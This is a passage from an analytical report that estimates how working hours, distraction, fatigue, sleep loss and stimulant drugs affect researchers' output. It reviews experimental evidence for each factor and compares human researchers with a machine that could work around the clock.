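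The peaks of the separate curves also cannot describe one ideal schedule. Output peaked at about 28 hours a week of "regimented" work, meaning duties that a person had to perform at a specific place, such as lecturing or supervising a laboratory. Someone with that many hours of such duties could hardly be on campus for only 10 to 20 hours, where the workplace curve peaked. With only 194 people, some of the bumps may be noise. That may include the dip in productivity between 24 and 35 workplace hours, which Van Zelst and Kerr attributed to less capable "pluggers" who stayed late to look industrious, though they admitted that they had no specific evidence for this.

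The simple correlations are also weak. With age held constant, output correlated at −0.19 with workplace hours and −0.06 with hours worked at home, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Workplace hours would predict less than 4% of the variation in output, and this link could just as well come from productive people avoiding the office. The survey is compatible with long hours raising output, lowering it or having no effect.

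### A range for *b*

For research, an exponent *b* between 0.4 and 0.9 seems defensible. The low end comes from the model by Bertolotti and colleagues and suits researchers who depend heavily on equipment and money. The high end is close to the exponents for the call-centre agents and the women cutting shell forgings. Rested workers might have had a slightly higher exponent, but returns should be lower in research than in jobs where there is always another call to take or shell to cut. Theorists, who need little besides time, probably belong near the top of the range. The exponent could exceed 1 for people with very few hours, since someone who does research for three hours a week may need all three to recall where they left off.

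The support for this range is weak. None of it comes from measuring the same researchers' output at different hours. The low end depends on an assumed formula and hypothetical questions, and the high end on routine and manual work. The longest week in the factory data was 72.5 hours, so applying any of these exponents to a machine that works all 168 hours extrapolates to more than twice that length. A machine that did research all week would work about nine times a professor's 18.5 hours. If its hours were as good as the professor's, its output would be 2.4 times the professor's with a *b* of 0.4, and 7.2 times with a *b* of 0.9.

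## Distraction and mind-wandering during working time

A professor who reports 18 hours of research a week probably spends some of that time reading the news, messaging friends and planning dinner. In the output formula, *f* is the share of reported research time spent thinking about research. Nobody has measured *f* directly in researchers, but studies of attention in other people give some idea of its size.

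### How psychologists measure attention

A *thought probe* asks people at random moments what they were just thinking about, and the share of off-task answers estimates the share of time they spend off task. The estimate depends heavily on the probe's wording. For example, a biologist who has an idea for one paper while revising another is thinking about "something else" but is still doing research.

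Logs of computer use record which programs and websites people have open, and for how long. They don't rely on anyone's memory or honesty, but they don't show what people are thinking about. A log would show a mathematician as idle while she worked on a lemma in her head, and would count time she spent planning a holiday with a manuscript open as work.

Tests of sustained attention use tasks so dull that lapses cause mistakes. In the gradual onset continuous performance task, or gradCPT, people watch a stream of pictures and press a key when they see a city but not when they see a mountain. Cities appear 90% of the time, so pressing soon becomes a habit, and people whose minds drift tend to press for mountains too. Such a test measures how well people can concentrate for about five minutes when asked. It is a poor measure of how much they concentrate in the office, especially since attention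 declines over a long session, but it is good for detecting changes.

### How often minds wander

The best-known estimate of mind-wandering comes from *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010), which used an iPhone app to contact volunteers at random moments of their waking day. The app asked what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. The 2,250 adults analyzed gave about eight answers each and reported mind-wandering in 46.9% of them. The rate was at least 30% during every activity except making love.

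That puts *f* at 0.7 or less for working time in general. Interesting work may not reduce mind-wandering much, because what people were doing explained only 3.5% of the variation between people in how often their minds wandered.

Researchers may do better than this. The volunteers came from all 86 major occupational categories, and many of those jobs leave people free to think about other things. People who are deep in thought may also ignore their phones, which would make mind-wandering look more common than it is. Thoughts about a second research project also counted as mind-wandering.

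Killingsworth and Gilbert note that their rate of mind-wandering is considerably higher than laboratory experiments usually find. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012), minds wandered more during an easy task than during one that taxed memory. Research is demanding, so it may hold attention better than most work. But being stuck on a problem seems to make the mind wander more, and researchers are often stuck.

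### Interruptions in offices

*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) summarizes research in which observers followed 36 office workers, including software developers, for about three days each and timed everything the workers did to the second. They spent about ten and a half minutes on a project before they switched or someone interrupted them. The workers caused 44% of the interruptions themselves, for example by checking email or leaving their desks.

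The workers returned to 82% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. This figure measures how long they were away from the work, though people often quote it as the time it takes to regain concentration. They dealt with about two other projects on average before returning, so they probably spent most of the 23 minutes working.

An interruption often lowers *s*, the share of a researcher's working hours that goes to research, rather than *f*. If a colleague comes in to discuss the budget, for example, the conversation counts as administration. Only the time it takes to get back into the research afterwards lowers *f*. The office workers said this took a lot of time, but the observers didn't measure it. If it took one minute in every stretch of ten and a half, it would use up about a tenth of working time, and three minutes would use up more than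 a quarter. Researchers who can close their doors probably switch tasks less often.

*Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of just 2.8 seconds increased errors in a sequential task. But people also compensate for interruptions. In a laboratory experiment that Mark describes, people answered emails with and without interruptions. They finished faster when interrupted, not counting the time the interruptions took, but they wrote less and felt more stress. Researchers may find it harder to compensate this way, because a proof is harder to shorten than an email.

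### Trials that removed distractions

If distraction limits output, removing it should raise output. Blocking websites is a simpler test of this than giving workers drugs that can improve attention, because it changes only their surroundings.

Marotta and Acquisti (2017), in *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity*, a preliminary draft, ran the trial that comes closest to measuring output. They recruited 455 people who did small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, and had them install a blocking app called Freedom. They then divided them at random into three groups:

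- For one group, the app blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday.
- The second group could choose what to block and when.
- For the third group, the app blocked nothing.

In the first week, the imposed block raised hourly earnings by about 24% relative to the group with no blocking. Workers whose sites were blocked also made about 40% fewer mistakes in a proofreading task. Workers who could choose their own settings showed no significant improvement. About 30% of them never used the app, and the rest blocked sites for an average of only 1.5 hours a day.

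The 24% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 3% to nearly 60%. By the second week, the workers with the imposed block were earning about as much per hour as they had before the trial. They earned more than the group with no blocking only because that group's hourly earnings had dropped by about a quarter, for reasons that are unclear. The jobs were also short and simple, so workers who finished them faster earned more. A researcher who spends an hour off Facebook may still be stuck on the same problem at the end of it.

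Blocking distractions too strictly can reduce working time. Chen and Chan (2026), in *Less Is Not Always More*, ran a four-week randomized experiment with custom software that logged computer use. Blocking part of people's social media increased the time they spent working, but blocking all of it reduced that time. In Haley's article *Do Social Media Blockers Actually Boost Productivity?*, Chan attributes this to a kind of withdrawal, in which people keep thinking about social media or need to unwind in some other way. This suggests that some off-task time is rest and taking away one distraction mostly makes room for another. However, Chen and Chan measured how long people worked, not what they got done.

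Other workplace trials relied on self-reports. In *How Blocking Distractions Affects Workplace Focus and Productivity* (Mark, Iqbal and Czerwinski, 2017), 32 information workers spent five ordinary days at work and then five days with blocking software. They rated their focus and productivity higher with the software, but there was no control group, and people who know that a tool should help them tend to report that it does. *Effects of Individual Differences in Blocking Workplace Distractions* (2018), by the same researchers, found that blocking helped most among people who felt less in control of their work, who also tended to be less conscientious. If that holds generally, highly disciplined scientists have less to gain. In *Less social media use* (Brailovskaia, Becherer and colleagues, 2024), 84 German employees cut their social media use by 30 minutes a day for a week, while 82 carried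 on as usual. The group that cut back reported being more satisfied and more engaged with their work.

The largest of these trials tested attention but not work. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports on 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. A randomly chosen half started at once, and the others served as a control group for two weeks before starting. Everyone took the gradCPT at the start, after two weeks and after four.

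Daily screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161. Each group's attention test scores rose during its two weeks of blocking, and the control group's scores did not change while it waited. The effect size across both groups was 0.23. Castelo and colleagues compare this to being ten years younger, or to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD.

Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block running for at least 10 of the 14 days, so full compliance could have a larger effect, but the effect size in that group was only 0.26. Most participants had joined wanting to use their phones less, and they knew what the trial was about, so some may have tried harder on the second test.

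These trials show that removing distractions can improve attention and can raise output in simple piecework. None of them measured the output of researchers.

### Ideas that come off task

Time off task may still contribute to research if good ideas come when people aren't trying to have them. Poincaré described how a key idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he had not been thinking about the problem.

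In two studies reported in *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked 72 physicists and 113 professional writers to describe their most important creative idea of the day, every night for one or two weeks. Participants also reported what they had been doing and thinking about when the idea came. An idea counted as a product of mind-wandering if the person had been doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the problem. About 20% of ideas met this definition in both studies. Participants rated these ideas as no less creative or important than the others, both on the day and three or six months later.

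Mind-wandering seemed most useful to people who were stuck. In the first study, it accounted for 26% of the ideas that came at an impasse, compared with 14% of those that came during steady progress. In the second, the figures were 20% and 9%.

The two professions differed in what people were doing when their ideas came:

| Activity when the idea came | Physicists | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Actively pursuing the project | 60–66% | 54–55% |
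| Working on another work problem | 21–22% | 10–13% |
| Doing something unrelated to work | 12–19% | 33–35% |

The figure of 20% is therefore too high for physicists, because at most 12% to 19% of their ideas could have met the definition. If they worked 50 hours a week and were awake 16 hours a day, they also spent more waking time away from work (62 hours a week) than at it. They would then have had their best ideas five to nine times as often per hour while working as while doing other things. This comparison is rough because it assumes their working hours and counts only one idea a day.

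Gable and colleagues' results are also mostly about time off, which *f* doesn't cover. If a physicist's thoughts drifted while she was working on a paper at her desk and an idea came, they counted the idea as on task. Their study therefore supports taking walks and going home in the evening more than daydreaming at work.

### Whether breaks help, and whether wandering is the reason

Setting a problem aside and returning to it later, which psychologists call *incubation*, seems to help. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), which pooled earlier experiments, found a positive effect overall, with larger gains on tasks where people come up with many different ideas. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 52 studies and found an effect size of 0.39.

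It is much less certain that breaks work because people's minds wander. The main evidence was an experiment by Baird and colleagues, in which people listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick, took a break and tried again. Those who did an easy task during the break improved more than those who did a hard task, rested or had no break. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, repeated the comparison of easy and hard tasks with 443 people in two studies and found no benefit from mind-wandering. Their first study was a weak test because people tried the uses task only after the break, so they had little to incubate. But Murray and colleagues also describe two other teams whose participants attempted the problem before the break, and neither team found a link between mind-wandering and creativity.

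Some studies link mind-wandering to better performance. Murray and colleagues mention one experiment in which people whose minds wandered more during a break then solved more word puzzles. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) found a similar link in a preregistered study of creative writing. These links don't show that mind-wandering caused the improvement, since people whose minds wander easily may differ in other ways.

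A machine could probably get much of the benefit of a break by switching to another problem. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of incubation was about the same however demanding the activity during the break was. According to their diaries, the physicists had more of their ideas while working on another work problem than while doing something unrelated to work. Liu and colleagues also found that breaks helped most when people had seen misleading cues, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting go of a wrong approach. A machine could do this more thoroughly than a person by starting again with only the problem statement.

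Switching tasks would be a poorer substitute for a break if the benefit comes from slow unconscious work on the problem, or from chance encounters with things outside research. The machine would then need something more like a human's day off. The experiments also used puzzles that take minutes, so they may be weak evidence about impasses that last months.

### A range for *f*

A plausible range for *f* in research is 0.6 to 0.9, with 0.75 as a middle value. The phone survey suggests 0.7 or less for work in general, and time spent recovering from interruptions could lower it further. Researchers should have a higher *f* than the average worker because they choose their problems and because thoughts about other research count as on task. The Mechanical Turk trial is consistent with the middle of the range. Blocking two websites raised output by 24%, which would imply that *f* was about 0.8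 beforehand if the block had removed all distraction. It can't have removed all of it, so the true value was probably lower.

Counting the ideas that come during mind-wandering changes *f* little. If a minute of daydreaming at work produces a fifth as much as a focused minute, which is a generous assumption given the physicists' diaries, an *f* of 0.75 rises to 0.8.

The gain from perfect focus also depends on *b*, the return to hours, which is probably between 0.4 and 0.9. A researcher with an *f* of 0.9 and a *b* of 0.4 would gain 4%, while one with an *f* of 0.6 and a *b* of 0.9 would gain 58%. With the middle values of 0.75 and 0.65, the gain is about 21%.

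## Fatigue and lost sleep

A researcher can be fully on task and still work badly because they are tired. The output formula accounts for this with *q*, the quality of an average working hour compared with a rested one. Too little sleep and long stretches of hard thinking both make people tired, but they have different effects. Sleep also takes up time, but that reduces the hours available for work, not their quality.

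### The hours that sleep takes

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is asleep for 56 of the week's 168 hours. American professors work about 50 of the remaining 112, which leaves 62 waking hours in which they could do more research but mostly don't. If they no longer needed sleep, they would probably spend only some of the extra time working. If they divided it the way they divide their waking hours now, their working week would grow by half, to 75 hours, and their research time would rise from about 18.5 hours to 28. If the return to hours, *b*, is between 0.4 and 0.9, their output would rise by 18% to 44%.

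For a machine that works all 168 hours, the longer week already includes this gain.

### What too little sleep does

People who sleep six hours a night often feel they have got used to it. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) tested whether people do adapt to short sleep, using 48 healthy adults in two laboratory experiments. In one, they randomly assigned people to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 days. In the other, people went three nights without sleep.

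In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance on every cognitive task got worse over the days, until the deficits matched those of people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. The participants were largely unaware of this. Their sleepiness ratings went up at first but then rose only a little, and the four-hour group did not feel clearly sleepier than the six-hour group.

Lapses of alertness rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, which leaves 8.2 hours for sleep. Someone who spends six hours a night in bed exceeds that limit by at least 2.2 hours a day, or about 30 hours in two weeks. Researchers who sleep six hours a night could therefore be working below their best without knowing it, and a survey about tiredness might not detect it.

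The main thing they would lose is alertness. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, pooled 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours, with 1,533 participants in all. The harm depended heavily on the kind of test:

| What the test measured | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | −0.76 |
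| Working memory (accuracy) | −0.56 |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory (recall) | −0.38 |
| Processing speed (reaction time) | −0.30 |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | −0.13 |

An effect size of −0.76 would move an average person down to about the 22nd percentile of rested people, while −0.13 would move them only to the 45th. The tests of simple attention use very dull tasks, such as pressing a button whenever a signal appears. The reasoning tests included Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern.

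The effect on reasoning was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that sleep loss doesn't impair reasoning. The estimate came from only 12 sets of results, which ranged from a slight improvement to a very large loss. Lim and Dinges also left out studies of decision-making, many of which used complex, realistic scenarios, because the results were too varied to combine. Those scenarios may resemble research more than any test in the table does.

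Sleep scientists disagree about why sleep loss impairs some tasks more than others. Some think that engaging tasks hold people's attention, while monotonous ones require deliberate effort that tired people struggle to keep up. Others think that sleep loss particularly impairs the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is important for planning and self-control. In one experiment that Lim and Dinges describe, 36 hours without sleep impaired people's verbal fluency and their memory for when things had happened, but not their ability to recognise things they had seen. On the first view, a tired biologist might mislabel samples but could still think well about an absorbing problem, whereas on the second, the thinking would suffer too.

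Later work mostly supports the ranking in the table. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, a 2012 experiment, tested the same people repeatedly on many kinds of task. Both short nights and nights without sleep harmed alertness and sustained attention more than working memory, and performance fell no more on harder versions of the memory task than on easy ones. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* found moderate harm to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. The evidence on problem solving and flexible thinking is still mixed, according to *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (2024).

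A long sleep at the weekend may not undo the effects of several short nights. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights, then had a recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the more mental work they got through, but their vigilance did not recover in the same way. Drugs such as modafinil can restore some alertness in people who have missed sleep, but they don't replace the sleep.

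### Longer nights and naps in Chennai

*The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor* (Bessone, Rao and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that gave more sleep to people who were short of it and measured their output at work. Most sleep experiments instead take sleep away from people who normally get enough and test them in a laboratory. The researchers hired 452 low-income adults in Chennai, India, for about a month of data entry. Wrist-worn motion sensors showed that these workers slept only about 5.5 hours a night, despite spending 8 hours in bed, because they kept waking up.

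For three weeks, a randomly chosen group received advice, encouragement and equipment to help them sleep at home. They slept 27 minutes longer a night, but their productivity, cognition and well-being did not measurably improve, and they worked slightly less. By contrast, workers who could take a short nap at the office in the early afternoon became about 2% more productive, and their cognition and well-being improved. But the nap took time out of the working day, so they earned less than people who worked during that time.

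The difference probably comes from the quality and timing of the sleep. Participants got the extra night sleep by spending longer in bed in the same homes, so it was probably as broken as the rest. They took the naps in a quiet room at a time of day when alertness tends to dip, shortly before hours of work. Twenty-seven extra minutes may also be too little to help someone who is short by two or three hours a night. The trial can't rule out that a full night of unbroken sleep would have raised output a lot.

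These small effects still suggest that better-rested researchers would probably gain little from sleeping somewhat more. Data entry depends on alertness and requires little reasoning, so lost sleep should affect it more than it affects research. Yet workers who slept 5.5 broken hours a night gained only 2% from naps and nothing measurable from longer nights.

### How performance declines during tests and school days

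Hard thinking also tires people who have slept well. In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital* (2022), Brown, Kaur and colleagues gave children in six primary schools around Lucknow, India, tests lasting 12 to 30 minutes. They put the questions in random order and allowed plenty of time. Children were about 12% less likely to get a question right at the end of a test than at the beginning.

Brown and colleagues ran the trial mainly to see whether practice makes people tire more slowly. They randomly assigned 1,636 pupils to an ordinary study period or to sessions of about 20 minutes' unbroken work on a tablet. In these sessions, some pupils did maths problems and others did puzzles without words or numbers, such as mazes. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, both the maths and puzzle groups' performance declined about 22% less in the second half of a test than that of pupils in the ordinary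 study period. Their school grades rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, even in Hindi and English, which they had not practised. Their performance still declined more slowly three to five months later.

Researchers probably tire more slowly than these children, because they have had decades of such practice and because people who hate long stretches of thinking rarely become researchers. But Brown and colleagues also found substantial declines among adults who work full-time in data entry.

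Over a whole school day, the decline seems to be much smaller. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) analysed about two million tests that 570,000 Danish schoolchildren took between 2009 and 2013. The time of each test depended on the class schedule and on when the computer room was free, so children tested late in the day were not noticeably different from the others. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation.

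The effects were largest for weaker pupils. At the 10th percentile of scores, each hour lowered performance by 1.3% of a standard deviation and a break raised it by 2.7%. At the upper end, each hour lowered performance by only 0.4% and breaks made no difference. At that rate, a strong pupil's performance would fall by only about 3% of a standard deviation over an eight-hour day.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Sievertsen analysed this paper's data, which came from Danish government records.

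The large decline within half an hour and the small one over a day are compatible if changing activity restores most of what concentration uses up. Being awake for a long time doesn't seem to impair rested people's performance much. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, a laboratory study from 2026, well-rested adults performed about equally well throughout 16 waking hours. The performance of people on short sleep varied much more and was worst early in the morning, after 21 hours awake.

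### Why hard thinking is tiring

One theory is that mental effort uses up a limited resource. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that people who use self-control on one task have less of it left for the next, an effect they called *ego depletion*. In later versions of the theory, the proposed resource was blood glucose.

Many small experiments seemed to confirm ego depletion, with an average effect size of about 0.6, but large replications did not. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.04 from 23 laboratories and about 2,100 people. In 2021, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues reported 0.06 from 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. Both replications used short tasks, so they are weak evidence about a full day of hard work. But the theory has other problems. The brain's total energy use hardly changes with what a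 person is thinking about, and a shared supply of fuel would not explain why people can look at things all day without exhausting themselves.

A rival theory is that fatigue is a growing aversion to effort. On this view, tired people could carry on, but their brains increasingly push them towards something easier or more rewarding. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* (2013) reports evidence of such an aversion from brain scans: people later avoided a task more if it had strongly engaged part of their prefrontal cortex. Exhausted people also tend to perform better when offered more money, which supports the theory.

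Fatigue doesn't seem to be only a lack of reasons to continue, however, because rewards can improve performance without improving endurance. Brown and colleagues offered some pupils toys and other prizes for high test scores. The prizes raised scores at the start of the test by 13 to 16 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, but pupils' performance declined at least as fast as it did without prizes. By the end, the benefit had shrunk to about 6 points, although the shrinkage was only marginally significant.

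Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters ... economic decisions*, tried to combine the two theories by looking for a physical reason why mental effort becomes harder to sustain. They had 40 people in Paris work for six and a quarter hours on tasks with letters on a screen. Of these, 24 did hard versions, such as saying whether each letter matched the one three places earlier. The other 16 did easy versions, such as comparing each letter with the previous one.

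Both groups answered more than 80% of the questions correctly all day. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in each of the five sessions, with no sign that it fell faster in the group with the hard tasks. The two groups also reported similar increases in tiredness.

Between blocks of letters, participants could choose a small reward that required little or no waiting or effort, or €50 that required more. As the day went on, people doing the hard tasks chose the small reward more often, while people doing the easy tasks did not. The hard-task group's pupils also dilated less while they were deciding, which suggests that they put less thought into the choice.

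By the end of the day, people doing the hard tasks had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. Nerve cells use glutamate to signal to one another, but too much can be harmful. Wiehler and colleagues propose that the brain prevents a harmful build-up by making further control take more effort. On this account, fatigue has a physical basis, but it mainly affects what people are willing to do.

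The experiment was small, and its central result is not very strong. The shift towards easy options would have appeared by chance about 2% of the time if hard work had no effect, and two other measures from the same model of people's choices showed no difference. But the team had found a similar shift in earlier experiments. The chemistry is less settled. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* (2025) compared individuals and covered a different frontal region. People with a middling level of glutamate were the most willing to make a mental effort, while lactate and aspartate were associated with an aversion to it.

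This change in choices matters a great deal for research, whatever its chemical cause. Participants in an experiment have to do the assigned task, but a tired mathematician can put off a difficult lemma and spend the afternoon tidying up references. If the mathematician made no mistakes, a test of accuracy would show no fatigue, even though the afternoon contributed very little to the proof.

### Whether a machine needs something in place of sleep

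Losing sleep harms memory as well as alertness. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* pools experiments in which people missed sleep before or after learning something. Missing sleep beforehand harmed memory with an effect size of 0.62, presumably in part because tired people take in less. Missing sleep afterward had an effect size of 0.28, which fits the theory that the sleeping brain strengthens new memories, a process called *consolidation*. Sleep may also clear chemicals that build up during a day's work. Mathias Pessiglione, who worked on the Paris experiment, says in Technology Networks' *Mental fatigue may involve a toxic buildup of chemicals in the brain* that there is good evidence that sleep removes glutamate from the junctions between nerve cells.

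Sleeping hours therefore contribute to research, because a scientist who skipped sleep would remember less of what they had read and tried. The output formula omits this because it holds ability fixed.

A machine doesn't build up glutamate as it works, and it can retrieve any file it has saved. To get better at a project over weeks, it may still need a substitute for the memory consolidation that happens during sleep, because a complete record of what it tried doesn't by itself show what to try next. It would have to select what was worth keeping, then summarise it or retrain on it. This would take some computing power, but there is no obvious reason for it to take a third of every day, and a second copy of the machine could do it while the first kept working.

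### How much worse a tired hour is

Judging by tasks set by someone else, *q* is high. In the Paris experiment, accuracy in an average session was only about two percentage points lower than in the first. The strongest Danish pupils' performance barely fell over a day. The Indian children's performance fell more, but if it fell steadily by 12% during a test, their average loss was about 6%. They were also much younger than any researcher.

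Lost sleep lowers *q* less than the experiments might suggest, because it mainly causes lapses of attention. Lapses are time off task, so they count towards *f*, and only the harm to on-task thinking should count towards *q*. The phone survey behind the range for *f* sampled people at random moments, including when they were short of sleep, so it already includes some of these lapses. Together, these results suggest an upper end of about 0.95 for *q*.

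The lower end depends on what researchers do when they are tired and can choose their own work. Hardy put the limit of creative mathematics at about four hours a day, and Wiehler and colleagues note that professional chess players typically start making uncharacteristic mistakes after four or five hours of play. Suppose a researcher works ten hours a day, four at full quality and six at half quality. If research is spread evenly over the day, *q* is (4 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7. The one-half figure is a guess, since nobody has measured how much less a researcher achieves in the eighth hour than in the first.

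A reasonable range for *q* is thus 0.7 to 0.95, with 0.85 as a middle value. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that take seconds or minutes and have one right answer. In research, a bad decision made late at night can waste a month, which would make *q* lower than it is on these tasks. But researchers can reconsider the decision the next morning, which people doing these tasks usually cannot.

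If researchers were rested for every hour of work, output would rise by about 11%, using the middle values of 0.85 for *q* and 0.65 for *b*. At the ends of the two ranges, the gain could be as low as 2% or as high as 38%. The gain would be close to zero for a professor who does four hours of research each morning and leaves committees and email for the afternoon, because none of the research is done in the tired hours.

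## What stimulants and other cognitive enhancers change

Stimulant drugs keep people awake and make them more willing to work without giving them new knowledge or skill. A trial that compares a stimulant with a placebo therefore comes closest to testing the effects of wakefulness and drive separately from ability. In the output formula, the drug should raise *f* and *q*, and also *H* if people work longer, without changing *A*. If people solve far more problems with the drug than with the placebo, tiredness and lack of drive were probably holding them back. The separation isn't perfect, because the same drugs can also affect memory and flexible thinking.

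### How the drugs act

Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. The main prescription stimulants increase dopamine, which affects how rewarding an activity seems, and norepinephrine, which affects alertness.

As Bowman, Coghill and colleagues explain in *Not so smart?* (2023), methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) slows the removal of dopamine, and to a lesser extent norepinephrine, from the gaps between nerve cells. Amphetamine does the same and also makes nerve cells release more dopamine. Doctors prescribe both for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, has a weaker effect on dopamine and also alters several other signalling chemicals.

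### Tests on healthy adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy adults who were not short of sleep took a stimulant or a placebo. A positive effect size means that people did better with the drug:

| What the test measured | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
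| All tests together | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Holding back a habitual response | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Updating working memory | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | (one study) |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

Modafinil and methylphenidate have statistically significant but small overall effects, which would move an average person to about the 55th and 58th percentiles, respectively. Among the separate tests, only four effects are significant: modafinil's on updating, and methylphenidate's on habitual responses, recall and sustained attention.

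Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine, a form of amphetamine, doesn't improve cognition. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because its overall effect is as large as methylphenidate's, though less certain. One of its two very large effects comes from two studies and the other from three, and the results of those studies differ widely. *Doping in chess*, a review in German, ranks amphetamines above both modafinil and methylphenidate for wakefulness and sustained attention.

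The true effects may be smaller than the table suggests. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary statistics, many of which reported no effect. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find something. Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, tried to correct for this by estimating which results were missing. They pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants:

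| What the test measured | Effect size | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a habitual response | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Memory within 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Memory after an hour to a week | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The effect on longer-term memory is the most promising for researchers because they have to remember what they read. But the six largest results supporting it came from one laboratory.

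Reviewers disagree about how much modafinil improves cognition. Kredlow and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, pooled 19 trials and found an effect size of 0.10, with no significant difference between doses of 100 and 200 mg. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, were more favourable, though they did not pool effect sizes. They found consistent benefits on complex tests, but only half of the studies that used simple tests found better attention, learning and memory, and a few found worse creative thinking.

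In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), Battleday and Brem argue that healthy people already do so well on many simple tests that a drug has little left to improve. Ilieva and colleagues looked for this problem in their own data and found no sign of it. But they had little chance of detecting it, because they suspected scores near the top or bottom of the scale in only two of 24 studies of habitual responses and two of 20 studies of working memory.

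Users' impressions are a poor guide to a stimulant's cognitive effects. Ilieva and Farah report in *Enhancement stimulants* that their placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, found no effect on any of its many tests of memory, creativity and other abilities. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* reports that participants still felt the drug had helped them. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed an effect size of 0.2.

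Caffeine may help rested people about as much as the prescription drugs do. In a 2020 trial by Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*), caffeine improved sustained attention, methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, and modafinil had no significant effect. Many researchers already drink coffee, so they get some of this benefit.

### A packing problem

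Bowman and colleagues tested stimulants on a problem harder than most laboratory tests. Participants saw 10 or 12 items on a screen, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable set that a knapsack could hold. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight solves the easiest versions. In harder versions, that rule gives a wrong answer, and people have to search through combinations.

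Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. In each session, they took either 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in varying order, and tried eight problems twice. They had four minutes for each attempt, which was nearly always enough.

The drugs didn't significantly change how often participants found the best answer, which was about half the time. But the drugs made them work harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and added or removed items six or seven more times. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant. The sets participants chose were worth slightly less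 with the drugs than with the placebo.

Bowman and colleagues conclude that stimulants increase effort but lower its quality, which they measure as the average gain in value per move. But this measure falls whenever people make more moves and end up with the same value, so carefully double-checking a good answer counts as lower-quality effort. On stimulants, the first full knapsack people assembled also had less in common with the best one. This is a better sign of poorer thinking, because it suggests that they started less systematically.

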